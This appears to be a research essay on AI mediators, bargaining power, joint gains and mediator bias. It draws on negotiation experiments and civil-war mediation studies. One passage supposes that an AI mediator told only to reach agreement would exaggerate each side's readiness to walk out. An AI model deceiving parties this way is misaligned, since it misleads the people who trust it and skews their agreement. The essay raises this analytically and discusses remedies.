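# Can AI mediators find integrative agreements without favoring the stronger party?

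## Mediation, joint gains and bargaining power

In mediation, a third party, the mediator, helps others settle a dispute or make a deal but cannot impose an agreement. Divorcing couples use it, as do companies in contract disputes, unions and employers, and sometimes states. Mediators have traditionally been people, but software can now do much of the same work. An AI mediator, typically built on a large language model (a system trained on text to write and converse), can question each side, look for terms that suit both and draft the agreement.

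A mediated deal can be judged by whether the parties found the gains available to them and by how those gains were divided. Parties often find gains by each giving up what it values less in return for what it values more, and negotiation scholars call the result an integrative agreement. But parties rarely have equal bargaining power, and a mediator skilled at finding deals may still give most of the benefit to the stronger side. Determining whether an AI mediator can avoid this requires both evidence about how such systems behave and a definition of favoring the stronger party.

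### What a mediator does

The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2021), describes the usual course of a mediation in its *Notes on Mediation*. The parties choose a mediator and agree on how to proceed. They send the mediator short papers on the dispute and on what they hope to get, make opening statements, develop options and, if all goes well, draft a settlement. The mediator helps them work out what they need and which needs matter most, partly in joint meetings and partly in private ones, known as caucuses. Unlike judges, who normally must not talk to one side alone, mediators do so routinely, provided that the other side knows the meeting is taking place and that the mediator keeps confidential whatever a party asks.

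A judge's decision binds the parties, and so does the award of an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties appoint. A mediator doesn't have to decide who is right, and any party can walk out. UNCITRAL notes that many jurisdictions do not let a mediator act as arbitrator or judge in the same dispute unless the parties agree. This makes sense because few people would confide their real priorities to someone who might later rule against them.

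The line between a mediator and a party's own adviser is easier to miss because both offer help, but an adviser works for one side. *ABA Issues Formal Opinion*, a post on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably, summarizes an American Bar Association ethics opinion from October 2025. The opinion requires a lawyer who mediates to tell parties without a lawyer that the mediator does not represent them. It also forbids deceiving the parties, including about each other's bottom lines. Similarly, under the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), a mediator gives no legal advice and makes no decisions for the parties. The standards define impartiality as freedom from favoritism or bias, together with a commitment to assist everyone taking part.

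MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) presents a framework by the negotiation scholars Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch. It places AI in front of a party as its bargaining agent, beside it as a coach, behind it as support for its team, or between the parties as a mediator. Winning a better deal for one party is the job of an AI representative but would be a fault in an AI mediator, even if the two ran on the same model.

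A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk and leaves the terms to them, while an evaluative mediator suggests terms or gives an opinion on how a court would probably decide. Law professor Leonard Riskin classified these approaches in a grid. *Mapping Mediation* (1998), a reply to him, accepts that many mediators evaluate when talks stall but objects to calling this mediation. The professional texts leave some room for evaluation. UNCITRAL allows a mediator to recommend terms if the parties ask, and AFCC requires mediators to tell the parties that they may refuse any proposal, including the mediator's.

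This dispute over labels matters in practice. A forecast of what a court would do is also a forecast of what each side gets if talks fail, so a mistaken forecast can shift the whole negotiation. An AI system that develops packages of terms and proposes them to the parties is doing evaluative work, even if it words them tentatively.

### Two issues, two parties

A small bargaining problem from Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, makes the gains from trade easy to compute. Two parties must divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. Party 1 values a unit of A at 2 points and a unit of B at 1 point. Party 2 has the opposite priorities, with 1 point for A and 2 for B. If Party 1 receives *a* units of A and *b* units of B, the scores are:

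- Party 1: 2*a* + *b*
- Party 2: (100 − *a*) + 2(100 − *b*)

Splitting each issue in half gives each party 150 points, or 300 in total. Giving all of A to Party 1 and all of B to Party 2 gives each party 200, or 400 in total. The even split looks fair but wastes a quarter of the available value. The extra points come from trading units of one issue for units of the other. If Party 1 gives up one unit of B from its even share in exchange for one unit of A, it loses 1 point and gains 2, and so does Party 2. Fifty such swaps take each party from 150 to 200.

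If both parties had valued every unit at 1.5 points, no swap would have helped them both. Every division would have added up to 300 points, so one side's gain would have been the other's loss. Bargaining over a fixed total is called distributive. Integrative bargaining increases the total by trading across issues that the parties value differently, and the possible gain depends on how much their priorities differ. Most real negotiations involve both kinds, because parties who have found every useful swap must still settle who gets how much.

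A deal lies on the Pareto frontier when no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The parties can make swaps that benefit both until Party 1 holds all of A or Party 2 holds all of B, so the frontier consists of the deals that meet at least one of those conditions. It runs from 0 points for Party 1 and 300 for Party 2, through 200 each, to 300 for Party 1 and 0 for Party 2. The even split is not on the frontier, because Party 2 could get 225 points while Party 1 still got 150.

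AI agents can miss the trade too. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents bargain over versions of this problem in free conversation. The deals they reached were worth on average about 75 percent of the maximum with one Llama model and 76 percent with another, roughly what splitting everything in half would yield. A fixed format for making offers raised the larger model's average to about 84 percent but barely changed the smaller one's. Both models are well behind today's best, and the experiment had no mediator and did not vary the parties' power.

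A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no deal. (Negotiation texts call the best such option a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) Suppose Party 1's fallback is worth 160 points and Party 2's is worth 40. These two figures are an addition to Albayaydh and Zhao's problem. They make Party 1 the stronger party, in the sense that it has the better fallback.

| Outcome | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total | Do both accept? |
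|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 160 | 40 | 200 | – |
| Each issue split in half | 150 | 150 | 300 | No, Party 1 refuses |
| All of A to Party 1, all of B to Party 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 | Yes |
| All of A and 40 units of B to Party 1 | 240 | 120 | 360 | Yes |
| All of A and 79 units of B to Party 1 | 279 | 42 | 321 | Yes |

Party 1 turns down the even split because 150 is less than its fallback of 160. If nobody thinks of anything better, the talks fail and Party 2, which would have accepted 150, gets 40. The trade gives each party 200, which both prefer to their fallbacks. Their joint gains, meaning their combined gain over having no deal, are 200 points, of which Party 1 gets 40 and Party 2 gets 160. An integrative deal can therefore save the weaker party from having to take its fallback, and here that party even gets most of the gain. But if Party 1 could get more than 280 points elsewhere,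 no division would leave both parties at least as well off as their fallbacks.

Kim, Pinkley and Fragale (2005), in *Power Dynamics in Negotiation*, work through a similar impasse. One party has a fallback of 100, the other has a fallback of 200, and a deal is worth 330. Equal shares of 165 would leave the second party 35 short of its fallback, so it would walk away even though 330 is enough to satisfy both. They use the example to criticize an older formula that measures a party's dependence on a deal by dividing the value it places on the negotiation by the value of its fallback. Both ratios are 1.1 (110/100 and 220/200), which implies equal power and hence the equal shares that the second party would refuse. The parties in their example can agree only on an unequal division, whereas those in the two-issue problem can keep equal shares if they trade first.

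In the last row of the table, Party 1 takes all of A and most of B, and Party 2 ends up only 2 points above its fallback. Yet the deal lies on the Pareto frontier, and two parties who looked only at their own points would both sign it. A mediator that aimed only for a frontier deal acceptable to both sides would have no reason to prefer the trade at 200 each. Skill at finding joint gains therefore doesn't protect the weaker party when those gains are divided.

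### Where bargaining power comes from

A better fallback is only one source of bargaining power. Galinsky, Schaerer and Magee (2017), in *The four horsemen of power at the bargaining table*, define power as the probability that a negotiator will move the outcome toward his or her ideal. This power is relative, so a good fallback gives a negotiator less of it when the other side also has one. They identify four sources of power, which are alternatives (fallbacks), information, status and social capital, and rank the first two as generally more important. The ranking varies with culture, and status matters more and alternatives less where people accept steep hierarchies.

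A fallback works most directly as a threat to leave, but it also changes how people negotiate. In one experiment that Galinsky and colleagues report, negotiators with a strong alternative were three times as likely to try to make the first offer, and first offers strongly influence final terms. A poor alternative, however, can be worse than none, because it lowers a negotiator's opening demand. Party 2, with 40 points in mind, might ask for 80 when it could have had 200.

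Information can matter just as much. If Party 1 learns that Party 2 would get 40 without a deal, it can offer 42. Knowing the other side's priorities helps too. Galinsky and colleagues give the example of a recruiter and a job candidate who both want the job to be in the same city. Whoever reveals this first gives the other a chance to feign a different preference and "concede" the city in return for something else. Candor is therefore risky, yet an integrative trade of A for B depends on someone knowing what both parties want. A mediator who hears each side in private can spot the trade without either party having to reveal its preferences to the other first. But the mediator then holds the most sensitive information in the negotiation, and a leak to Party 1 could leave Party 2 with little more than its fallback.

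Galinsky and colleagues count negotiating expertise as a form of information, but it makes sense to treat skill separately, because two parties with the same facts can still differ greatly in how well they ask, argue and time their offers. Status is the respect a negotiator commands, and a demand is more likely to succeed when it comes from a high-status negotiator than from a low-status one. Social capital, or a party's network of contacts, works largely through the other sources of power. Contacts bring job offers and market information, and being well connected can raise a person's status.

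Control of the process also matters a good deal in mediation, though it is not among the four. UNCITRAL describes the parties as usually free to agree on the mediator, the procedure and the range of issues to discuss, but in practice one side may propose the mediator, set the deadline and write the first draft. If Party 1 offers the only draft and gives Party 2 until five o'clock to sign, the deal at 279 and 42 becomes a realistic outcome, even though Party 1 would also have accepted deals that were better for Party 2.

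Power also depends on what people believe. Kim and colleagues separate potential power, the underlying capacity to benefit from a deal, from perceived power, which is what the negotiators think each side has. If Party 1 could get only 100 points elsewhere but persuades everyone that the figure is 160, the negotiators stop considering the even split, even though Party 1 would have accepted it. Mediators can be misled in the same way because they usually hear only a party's claim about its fallback.

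### Three meanings of favoring the stronger party

A mediator can be accused of favoring the stronger party for quite different kinds of conduct, one of which is letting a better fallback count. To some extent this is hard to avoid. A mediator who cannot impose a deal cannot make Party 1 accept 150 when it can get 160 elsewhere, and insisting on the even split would hurt Party 2 most. People disagree about whether a fallback should do more than set the minimum a party will accept. A mediator could propose the deal that gives Party 1 240 and Party 2 120, because each side then gains 80 points over its fallback. Defenders of this rule, which is one of several for dividing gains, can say that it treats the parties alike, given where each of them started. Critics can answer that the starting points may be unjust. If Party 2's fallback is 40 only because it cannot afford to wait or to go to court,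 the rule gives it a smaller share because it is poor. Practitioners' standards do not settle the argument, but they do set an outer limit. Under AFCC's standards, a reasonable belief that the parties are about to make an unconscionable agreement is grounds for suspending or ending the mediation.

Responding to status cues is much harder to defend. A status cue is a feature of how a party presents itself, such as a title or a legal citation, that changes neither the facts of the case nor the value of any deal. If Party 1 signs its messages "Professor" and the mediator's proposal moves from 200 each to 240 and 120, the parties' fallbacks and priorities can't explain the change. *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) tells mediators not to act with partiality based on anyone's personal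 characteristics, background or performance at the mediation, which covers a party that simply argues more smoothly. Legal citations can be harder to classify, because citing a statute that improves Party 1's chances in court gives evidence about its fallback, and a mediator may reasonably take that into account. A citation is only a status cue if the statute has no bearing on the dispute.

Letting the stronger party shape the process is a separate wrong, because a mediator can treat every message evenhandedly while the negotiation still favors one side. The agenda may leave out what Party 2 cares about, or only Party 1's lawyers may have read the draft. Giving each side equal time would not fix this. UNCITRAL notes that fair treatment need not be equal treatment, since one party may need more of the mediator's time. AFCC goes further, saying that when only one party has a lawyer present,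 the mediator should consider the disparity and may pause the session, bring in support or end the mediation. The mediator may also have reason to stop if a party is using the process to gain an advantage.

Under AFCC's standards, the technology a mediator may use includes artificial intelligence and large language models, and the mediator should evaluate such tools regularly. This duty falls on a human mediator who can set the tool aside. When the AI system is itself the mediator, someone else has to notice if one party chose it, configured it or wrote the text it started from.

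## What unequal power does to negotiated agreements

Whether a mediator helps, and whom, depends on how the same parties would have done without one. Psychologists have studied unmediated bargaining between unequal parties for decades, mostly in the laboratory. They pair up students, give each a chart of how many points every possible term is worth, and set what each will get if the talks fail. Because the researchers write the charts, they know which trades were available and can measure both the pair's total and each side's share of it. In most of these experiments, the stronger party is the one who would get more if the talks failed. The findings are fairly consistent about each side's share but inconsistent about the pair's total.

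### Fallbacks and shares

In theory, a party with a better fallback should get more of the deal. Kim and colleagues offer a formula to replace the ratio they reject. A party's potential power is its own fallback plus whatever it brings to the deal beyond the other party's fallback. In their example, the two parties have fallbacks of 100 and 200 points and can make a deal worth 330. The first party brings 220 points, 20 more than the second party's fallback, so its power is 100 + 20 = 120. The second brings 110 points, 10 more than the first party's fallback, so its power is 200 + 10 = 210. The two figures add up to 330, which suggests dividing the deal in those amounts, with nearly two-thirds going to the party with the better fallback.

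Experiments mostly find that the more powerful negotiator gets a larger share. *Alternatives to Having a BATNA in Dyadic Negotiation* (Brett, Pinkley and Jackofsky, 1996) found that negotiators with a fallback scored higher and took a larger percentage of the pair's total than negotiators without one. When negotiators had a fallback and either a specific goal or confidence in their own ability, their share rose, but so did the rate of impasse.

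At least one experiment is a clear exception. Pinkley (1995) gave one side a fallback worth 4,500 points, when meeting in the middle on every issue was worth only 2,400, yet the strong negotiators got no better results for it. Wong (2015), in *Knowledge of Opponents' Power in Power-Asymmetric Negotiations*, suspected that they did not benefit because they did not know they were strong.

To test this, Wong had 112 pairs of London students negotiate a job contract for up to half an hour, with small cash payments for points. If the talks failed, employers kept 6,000 points and employees kept 1,200. The contract had six issues, some of which allowed trades. For instance, annual leave was worth up to 4,000 points to the employer and 1,600 to the employee, and the bonus had the reverse values. Meeting in the middle on every issue gave each side 6,400 points, while the best trades raised the combined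 total from 12,800 to 18,800. The experimenter told one side, both or neither what the other's fallback was, with 28 pairs in each condition.

| Who knew the other side's fallback | Strong party's share | Combined points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.5% | 16,929 |
| Only the strong party | 53.9% | 16,086 |
| Only the weak party | 51.6% | 17,964 |
| Both | 54.8% | 15,789 |

Employers got slightly less than half when neither side knew about the difference in fallbacks, even though the employer's was five times as large. If either side knew about the difference, the division shifted toward the employer. Because employers were always the stronger side, the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the comparison between roles.

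Before telling the negotiators anything, Wong also asked them to guess the other side's fallback. The employers, whose own fallback was worth 6,000 points, guessed 5,690 on average, and the employees, whose fallback was worth 1,200, guessed 1,375. People apparently assume that the other side's fallback is about as good as their own, so a good fallback protects its owner from a bad deal but gives little leverage until someone compares the two.

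### Conflicting results on joint gains

Some experiments found that unequal pairs make better deals. Pinkley, Neale and Bennett (1994), in *The Impact of Alternatives to Settlement in Dyadic Negotiation*, used fallbacks of 4,500 points, 2,200 points and nothing, with a middle-of-the-road compromise again worth 2,400. According to Wong, pairs with unequal fallbacks reached more efficient agreements than pairs with equal ones, even when one side had only 2,200 points and the other had nothing. Roloff and Dailey also found higher joint benefits and fewer impasses among unequal pairs. They attributed this partly to a greater willingness to settle, though the communication they measured left much of the difference unexplained.

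Other researchers found the opposite. Wong cites Mannix and Neale (1993), in which pairs with equal power reached more efficient agreements than pairs with unequal power. Wolfe and McGinn (2005) studied perceived relative power and also found that balance helped pairs create value. When only one of two business students could leave and negotiate with someone else, the pair argued more over the division, looked less for trades and ended with lower joint outcomes than pairs in which both or neither could leave. This happened only when each student was told to maximize their own results, not when they were told to consider both sides' results.

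Sometimes unequal power makes no detectable difference. *A Test of the Dual Concern Theory and Power Differential Effect* (Shearman, 2004) reports a role-play with 356 participants in which pairs could find a fully integrative deal if they exchanged enough information. Only about 12 percent of pairs found it, and unequal power did not significantly change their chances.

Reviewers have not settled whether power differences block the creation of mutual value. De Dreu (2014) concluded that they often do. In a later review, *Power and negotiation*, Schaerer, Teo and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say the conditions that matter most are the source of power, its distribution and the negotiators' competitiveness. Study designs differ a great deal on the source of power. Some researchers give the stronger side a better alternative, while others give it more alternatives or better odds of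 a profitable one.

How the fallback compares with an easy compromise probably matters as well. A negotiator with a fallback worth 4,500 points won't accept a compromise worth 2,400, so the pair must either find a trade or fail to agree. The party in the two-issue example whose fallback beat the even split is in the same position. In Wong's experiment, the strong side's fallback of 6,000 points was just below the 6,400 from a compromise, so the pair could still settle for the compromise. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Pinkley and colleagues found a benefit even when the better fallback was worth less than the compromise.

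Failed talks also complicate the comparison. Suppose half the pairs in the two-issue problem find the trade worth 400 points and the rest end talks and take fallbacks worth 200. The average is 300, the same as even splits would have produced, but a researcher who counts only completed deals would record 400. Inequality that leads to either a good trade or a breakdown would then look purely beneficial. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, who pooled 28 studies of negotiators' motives, found that the treatment of pairs without an agreement affected the results.

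Knowledge explains more of the conflict than any of these, at least in Wong's data. Every pair had the same unequal fallbacks, yet their combined points ranged from 84 percent of the maximum when both sides knew the difference to 96 percent when only the weak side did. Wong had no equal pairs for comparison, so the experiment can't tell whether inequality as such helps or hurts. It does show that strong negotiators can harm themselves by learning how strong they are. Multiplying the average shares by the average totals gives the employer roughly 8,700 points when only the employer knew and 9,300 when only the employee did. (Wong describes the percentages sometimes as shares of the whole and sometimes as shares of the surplus. If they are shares of the surplus over the fallbacks, the employer still does best when only the employee knows.)

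### How power gets in the way of trades

Wong could only speculate about why knowledge hurts when the strong side has it, but later experiments support a fairly specific explanation. Negotiators who know they are strong concentrate on getting a larger share. They say less about their own preferences and misjudge the other side's more often. These mistakes lead the pair to overlook trades that would have benefited both. In the two-issue example, a party that knows its counterpart has a poor fallback can press for more of both A and B without asking which one the counterpart would rather keep. The two sides also disagree about what is fair. Strong negotiators who know of their advantage think a fair agreement should reflect it, while weak ones tend to judge fairness by equality.

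The weaker party has more reason to look for a trade. Roloff and Dailey argued that it must offer something better than the stronger party's fallback without giving away everything it hoped to gain, and an integrative deal may be the only way to do both. This fits Wong's experiment, where combined points were high when only the employee knew about the difference in power. But to propose a trade, the weaker party must take the same risk of revealing its priorities, and knowing that it is weaker also seems to lower its demands. The employee's share fell from 52.5 to 48.4 percent when only the employee knew.

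If both sides hold back information, they are likely to miss the trade even when neither is trying to exploit the other. Shearman found that pairs who exchanged more information were more likely to reach the integrative deal, whatever their relative power. Hierarchy within one party can also reduce joint gains. In *Hierarchical Team Structures Limit Joint Gain in Interteam Negotiations*, Doyle, Chung and colleagues attribute the lower joint gains of hierarchical teams to how their members process information and how hard they press for value.

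Threats make it even harder for negotiators to be candid. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert studied negotiators who could punish each other. They predicted that a greater capacity to punish would reduce trust between cooperative negotiators, who would then exchange less information about their preferences and priorities, and they report that the greater capacity was disruptive. Cooperative negotiators are otherwise the most likely to share such information, so a threat may deprive a pair of its best chance of a trade even if nobody carries it out.

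Giebels, de Dreu and van de Vliert (1998) gave one of two negotiators the option of leaving to negotiate with someone else, and varied how they described that person. When the person was described as weak and submissive rather than strong and dominant, self-interested negotiators did less joint problem solving, made more threats and putdowns, and were less satisfied with what they got. They could leave in both cases, so the difference in their behavior came from how they pictured the person they could turn to.

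The weaker party can also be the more hostile one. *Effects of power on negotiations* describes a study of written scenarios with 279 participants in which powerful negotiators preferred collaborative strategies and powerless ones preferred competitive strategies. The powerless negotiators felt more threatened by the negotiation, which accounted for the difference. In both this study and a negotiation game with 138 participants, the effect of power depended on the topic. A mediator that expects the stronger party to be the obstacle could therefore misread a weaker party that is ready to compete.

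### Feeling strong and being strong

Negotiators can behave as though they had a good fallback when they have none. Brady, Inesi and Mussweiler, in *The power of lost alternatives in negotiations*, ran seven experiments with 2,538 participants and found that people who had lost an attractive alternative aimed higher, made more aggressive first offers and got better outcomes than people who had never had one. The lost alternative could no longer protect them from a bad deal, so it must have helped by changing what they expected of themselves. Schaerer, Schweinsberg and Swaab, in *Imaginary Alternatives*, found that powerless negotiators could also act powerfully after only imagining an attractive offer from elsewhere.

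Having more real alternatives can weaken a negotiator. *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations*, by Schaerer, Loschelder and Swaab, reports five studies in which negotiators with several alternatives made lower demands and did worse in distributive bargaining than those with one. The extra alternatives lowered their estimates of the least that either side would accept.

*The Psychology of Negotiation Alternatives*, a review, sorts such effects into four pathways. An alternative can change what negotiators hope for and will accept, how confident they feel, how they process information and resist social pressure, and what they signal to the other side. Signaling probably played little part in Wong's experiment. Only four of the 224 negotiators reported revealing their alternative, so the knowledge that shifted the shares came almost entirely from the experimenter.

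One way feeling powerful can gain a negotiator points is through the opening offer. Petrowsky and Loschelder (2025) count more than 45 studies that found an economic advantage in making the first offer, alongside others that found disadvantages. Wong notes that the link Magee and colleagues found between having a strong fallback and making the first offer holds only when the strong negotiators know both sides' fallbacks. If neither side knows both, the one who opens may simply be more confident.

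### What a third party could change

These experiments had no mediator, so we can only infer what they imply for mediation. Even a mediator who doesn't change either party's fallback can help when the parties fail to share their priorities, because they can confide in the mediator instead of in each other. A mediator can also pass on an offer without the threat that came with it. This doesn't change either party's power to punish the other, but it may keep the conversation on the issues.

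A mediator can also change the order of discussion. Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Negotiation in small groups*, found that groups that settled issues one at a time were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements than groups that negotiated them as a package. The two-issue example shows why. If the parties divide A equally and close the subject, they have no A left to offer when they come to B. The mediator could keep every issue open until the parties have compared whole packages.

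Encouraging goodwill is less certain to help. In the studies that De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon pooled, negotiators who cared about the other side's results achieved higher joint outcomes only when they were also reluctant to yield, or when their reluctance was unknown. Two considerate people who give way easily may settle on an even split and never look for a trade that would benefit both more. A mediator that coaxed the weaker party into being more flexible could get a quick agreement that was inefficient and bad for that party.

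Beliefs about fallbacks are harder to handle. Lax and Sebenius (1985), in *The Power of Alternatives or the Limits to Negotiation*, advise negotiators to expect inflated views of fallbacks and try to counter them. A mediator who does this may rescue a deal that one side was refusing because of a fallback it didn't really have. But when the strong party has underestimated its advantage, correcting the mistake could reduce both the weak party's share and the joint gains. Both fell when Wong's experimenter, a neutral outsider, told employers how little the employees had to fall back on.

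Telling only the weak party about the other side's fallback raised the combined score by about 1,000 points compared with telling neither. But based on the average shares, it appears that all or nearly all of the increase went to the employer, and the employee's score hardly changed. A mediator judged only by joint gains would have good reason to share that information, even though the benefit would go to the stronger party.

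## Bias and neutrality among human mediators

Wong's experimenter had no stake in the agreement between employers and employees, but mediators often have a stake or a bias. A state that mediates a war may be allied with one side, and a volunteer at a small-claims court has ordinary assumptions about who deserves to be paid. Some scholars of international conflict think a biased mediator can do more for peace than a neutral one, but some legal scholars argue that even mediators who try to be neutral can harm the weaker party. The evidence on both claims provides a more realistic standard for an AI mediator than perfect neutrality.

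### Why a party might believe a biased mediator

Saadia Touval argued in 1975 that mediators need not be impartial to be accepted or to succeed. By contrast, Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, thought that an honest broker had to be neutral above all. In later work with William Zartman, Touval described mediators as interested parties who use their leverage to extract concessions. A party may even welcome a mediator with ties to its opponent. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, point out that such ties can strengthen the belief that the mediator can deliver concessions.

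Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, gave another reason, which concerns the mediator's honesty. Mediators often warn one side that the other will fight unless it gets more. Kydd modeled when the side being warned should believe this. The numbers below come from running the model with the values in Kydd's illustrations, on a 100-point scale.

Player 1 holds 60 points and Player 2 holds 40. If they fight, the winner takes all 100 points, and Player 1 has a 40 percent chance of winning. Player 2 can therefore expect 60 points from a fight, minus its cost of fighting. Only Player 2 knows that cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 points. If it is below 20, Player 2 would rather fight than keep 40 points. Player 1, for whom a fight would cost 30 points, can try to prevent one by offering Player 2 a larger share. An offer of 60 points would always work, but it usually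 gives away more than necessary. Without more information about Player 2's cost, Player 1 does best by offering 55 points, which leaves a 12.5 percent risk of a fight.

A mediator now gets a tip about whether Player 2's cost is low enough to make Player 2 willing to fight, and the tip is correct 60 percent of the time. The results below assume that Player 1 believes whatever the mediator reports.

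| Mediator's tip | Mediator's report | Offer to Player 2 | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 is unwilling to fight | Unwilling (honest) | 50 | 20% |
| Player 2 is unwilling to fight | Willing (false) | 58 | 3% |
| Player 2 is willing to fight | Willing (honest) | 58 | 5% |
| Player 2 is willing to fight | Unwilling (false) | 50 | 30% |

A mediator who only wants peace will always report that Player 2 is willing to fight, because that report leads Player 1 to offer more, which lowers the risk of a fight. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the report even when it is true. A mediator who also wants Player 1 to do well has a reason not to ask it for needless concessions. If the mediator would also lose 30 points in a fight, honest reporting is its best choice only when it cares about Player 1's share between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as Player 1 does. A mediator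 with a stronger bias would hide from Player 1 that Player 2 is willing to fight, in order to avoid a concession.

Kydd uses the model to explain why Haig failed. Haig had an envoy tell General Galtieri, Argentina's leader, that the British would fight. This was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999, Russia warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, but acknowledges a rival explanation, that Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.

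A biased mediator's credibility doesn't necessarily help both parties. Kydd concludes that mediation makes conflict less likely, but with these values the risk averages 12.5 percent across the two equally common honest reports, the same risk Player 1 ran without a mediator. The average offer to Player 2 falls slightly, from 55 to 54, and Player 1 gains because it can adjust its offer to the tip. Bias can also hurt the favored side, so a mediator's sympathies don't reliably predict who will get the better deal. Kydd predicts that a mediator's favored party will make larger concessions in successful mediations than parties typically make under neutral mediators. He cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator.

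An AI mediator whose only instruction is to reach agreement would have the same incentive as Kydd's peace-seeking mediator to exaggerate each side's readiness to walk out. One remedy is a reputation for honesty. Kydd later found, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, that wanting to keep such a reputation could make up for limited bias or indifference. Another remedy is a fixed rule, as in some economic models that treat the mediator as an automaton that turns the parties' messages into instructions. To keep the parties honest, the automaton must sometimes let talks fail even when it knows enough to save them. Kydd doubts that a human mediator who wanted peace would do this. Software could in principle follow such a rule, though telling a language model to be neutral would not be enough to bind it.

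### Bias in civil-war mediation

Most contemporary armed conflicts are between governments and rebel groups, and the government usually has more military strength and international recognition. In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, Svensson (2013) reviews his own studies of mediation in these wars. In data from 1989 to 2003, mediators biased toward the government were particularly effective at securing settlements. He argues that governments fear rebels will misuse the recognition and power that a deal gives them, and that rebels can reduce this fear by accepting a mediator who is close to the government. According to Menninga's (2024) account of the same research in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, mediators biased toward the rebels had no comparable effect on whether the parties reached agreement. A high settlement rate is therefore weak evidence of fairness, since the mediators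 who did best on this measure favored the side that was usually stronger.

Bias also affects what the parties agree to. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) examined 124 peace agreements and found that biased mediation was more likely to lead to power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions for justice. Svensson argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and may rush the agreement, while biased ones insist on terms that protect their side or use their influence to make that side concede. Rebel-biased mediators tended to produce political power sharing and outside security guarantees, while government-biased mediators were more likely to produce territorial power sharing and amnesties for the government side. Svensson notes that an amnesty can make peace easier to accept but also lets human-rights abusers go free.

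The disagreement is partly over what counts as bias. According to Menninga, Savun (2008) distinguished absolute bias, a mediator's leaning toward one party considered alone, from relative bias, which takes account of the mediator's relationship with both. Savun argued that relative bias matters more to the outcome. A mediator with close ties to both sides could then be more balanced than its ties to either would suggest.

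Menninga applied a similar idea to teams. Nearly half of civil-war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. Teams that included a mediator biased toward each side were more likely to get an agreement, but only if the team was small. *Leanings and Dealings* reports a related result for international organizations that mediated civil wars between 1975 and 2004. Organizations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict. Each party may need a mediator it trusts, and a single neutral mediator doesn't always meet that need.

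Other researchers find no advantage in bias. In *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, both a theoretical model and a statistical analysis favored impartial mediators. *Biased Mediation*, which presents a newer model, concludes that parties will accept a mediator whose bias is not too strong, and that such a mediator can be just as effective as an unbiased one. However, according to PRIO (2025), a peace research institute in Oslo, outside powers that claimed to mediate conflicts in which they were fighting lacked credibility, and the domestic parties they opposed rejected them.

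None of the statistical studies could assign mediators to wars at random, so their results are hard to interpret. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. If so, comparing only those who did mediate leaves out some of the best candidates. Beber's argument depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective, and the article offers only qualitative evidence that they are. But selection is a problem for both sides of the debate. Menninga notes that parties tend to use mediation in the hardest disputes, while Svensson found that mediators from inside the conflict tended to take on the easiest ones. A mediator's record may therefore reflect the cases it took as much as its skill or neutrality.

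The studies may also define success too narrowly. A critique on E-International Relations, an academic website, objects that researchers who favor biased mediators look mainly at whether the parties made a deal and what it contained. It adds that short follow-up periods make mediators who push for quick agreement look more effective than those who help the parties reach their own solution.

### The case against informal justice

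In 1985 Richard Delgado and his co-authors argued that people are more likely to act on their prejudices in some settings than in others. American courts discourage prejudice through procedural rules and expectations of fairness, and informal dispute resolution gives up some of that protection. LaFree and Rack (1996), in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, connect this argument to an experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind. Law students judged a test case using a list of facts, some of which the law did not allow them to consider. When told to consider only the facts the law allowed, even students who admitted a personal bias gave less weight to the rest.

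Feminist scholars raised a related concern. According to LaFree and Rack, Trina Grillo, who wrote about the dangers of mediation for women in 1991, was among those who thought women might settle for less because they put relationships ahead of money. In a review the following year, Penelope Bryan concluded that women negotiating divorce and custody with former husbands were at an economic, social and psychological disadvantage. A mediator could be courteous to both spouses and still approve terms that reflected that disadvantage.

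Also in 1991, Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin looked at how mediators run the conversation and argued that the first story told frames the session, so the second speaker has to answer it instead of starting afresh. *Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias* describes a small-claims hearing that illustrates how this can happen. Doreen explains that she ended her friendship with Sheila because of Sheila's alleged illegal activities and history of violence. When the mediator asks for a response, Sheila first addresses Doreen's version of the facts, then the more emotional parts. She spends most of her turn defending herself. A mediator could reduce this effect by getting both accounts in writing before either party sees the other's.

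### Outcomes in a small-claims court

LaFree and Rack tested the critics' argument in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where they compared 312 small-claims cases decided by judges with 154 settled in mediation in 1990 and 1991. The claims were for no more than $5,000. Two volunteers usually conducted each mediation. They had at least 40 hours of training and were taught not to give opinions on settlements or likely court decisions. The researchers measured each outcome as the percentage of the claim that was awarded or agreed, so a higher percentage was better for the claimant. Most of the minority participants were Hispanic, and "Anglo" refers to non-Hispanic whites.

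| Group | Claimants in court | Claimants in mediation | Respondents in court | Respondents in mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 73.5% | 71.2% | 56.9% | 62.0% |
| Anglo women | 60.1% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 48.5% |
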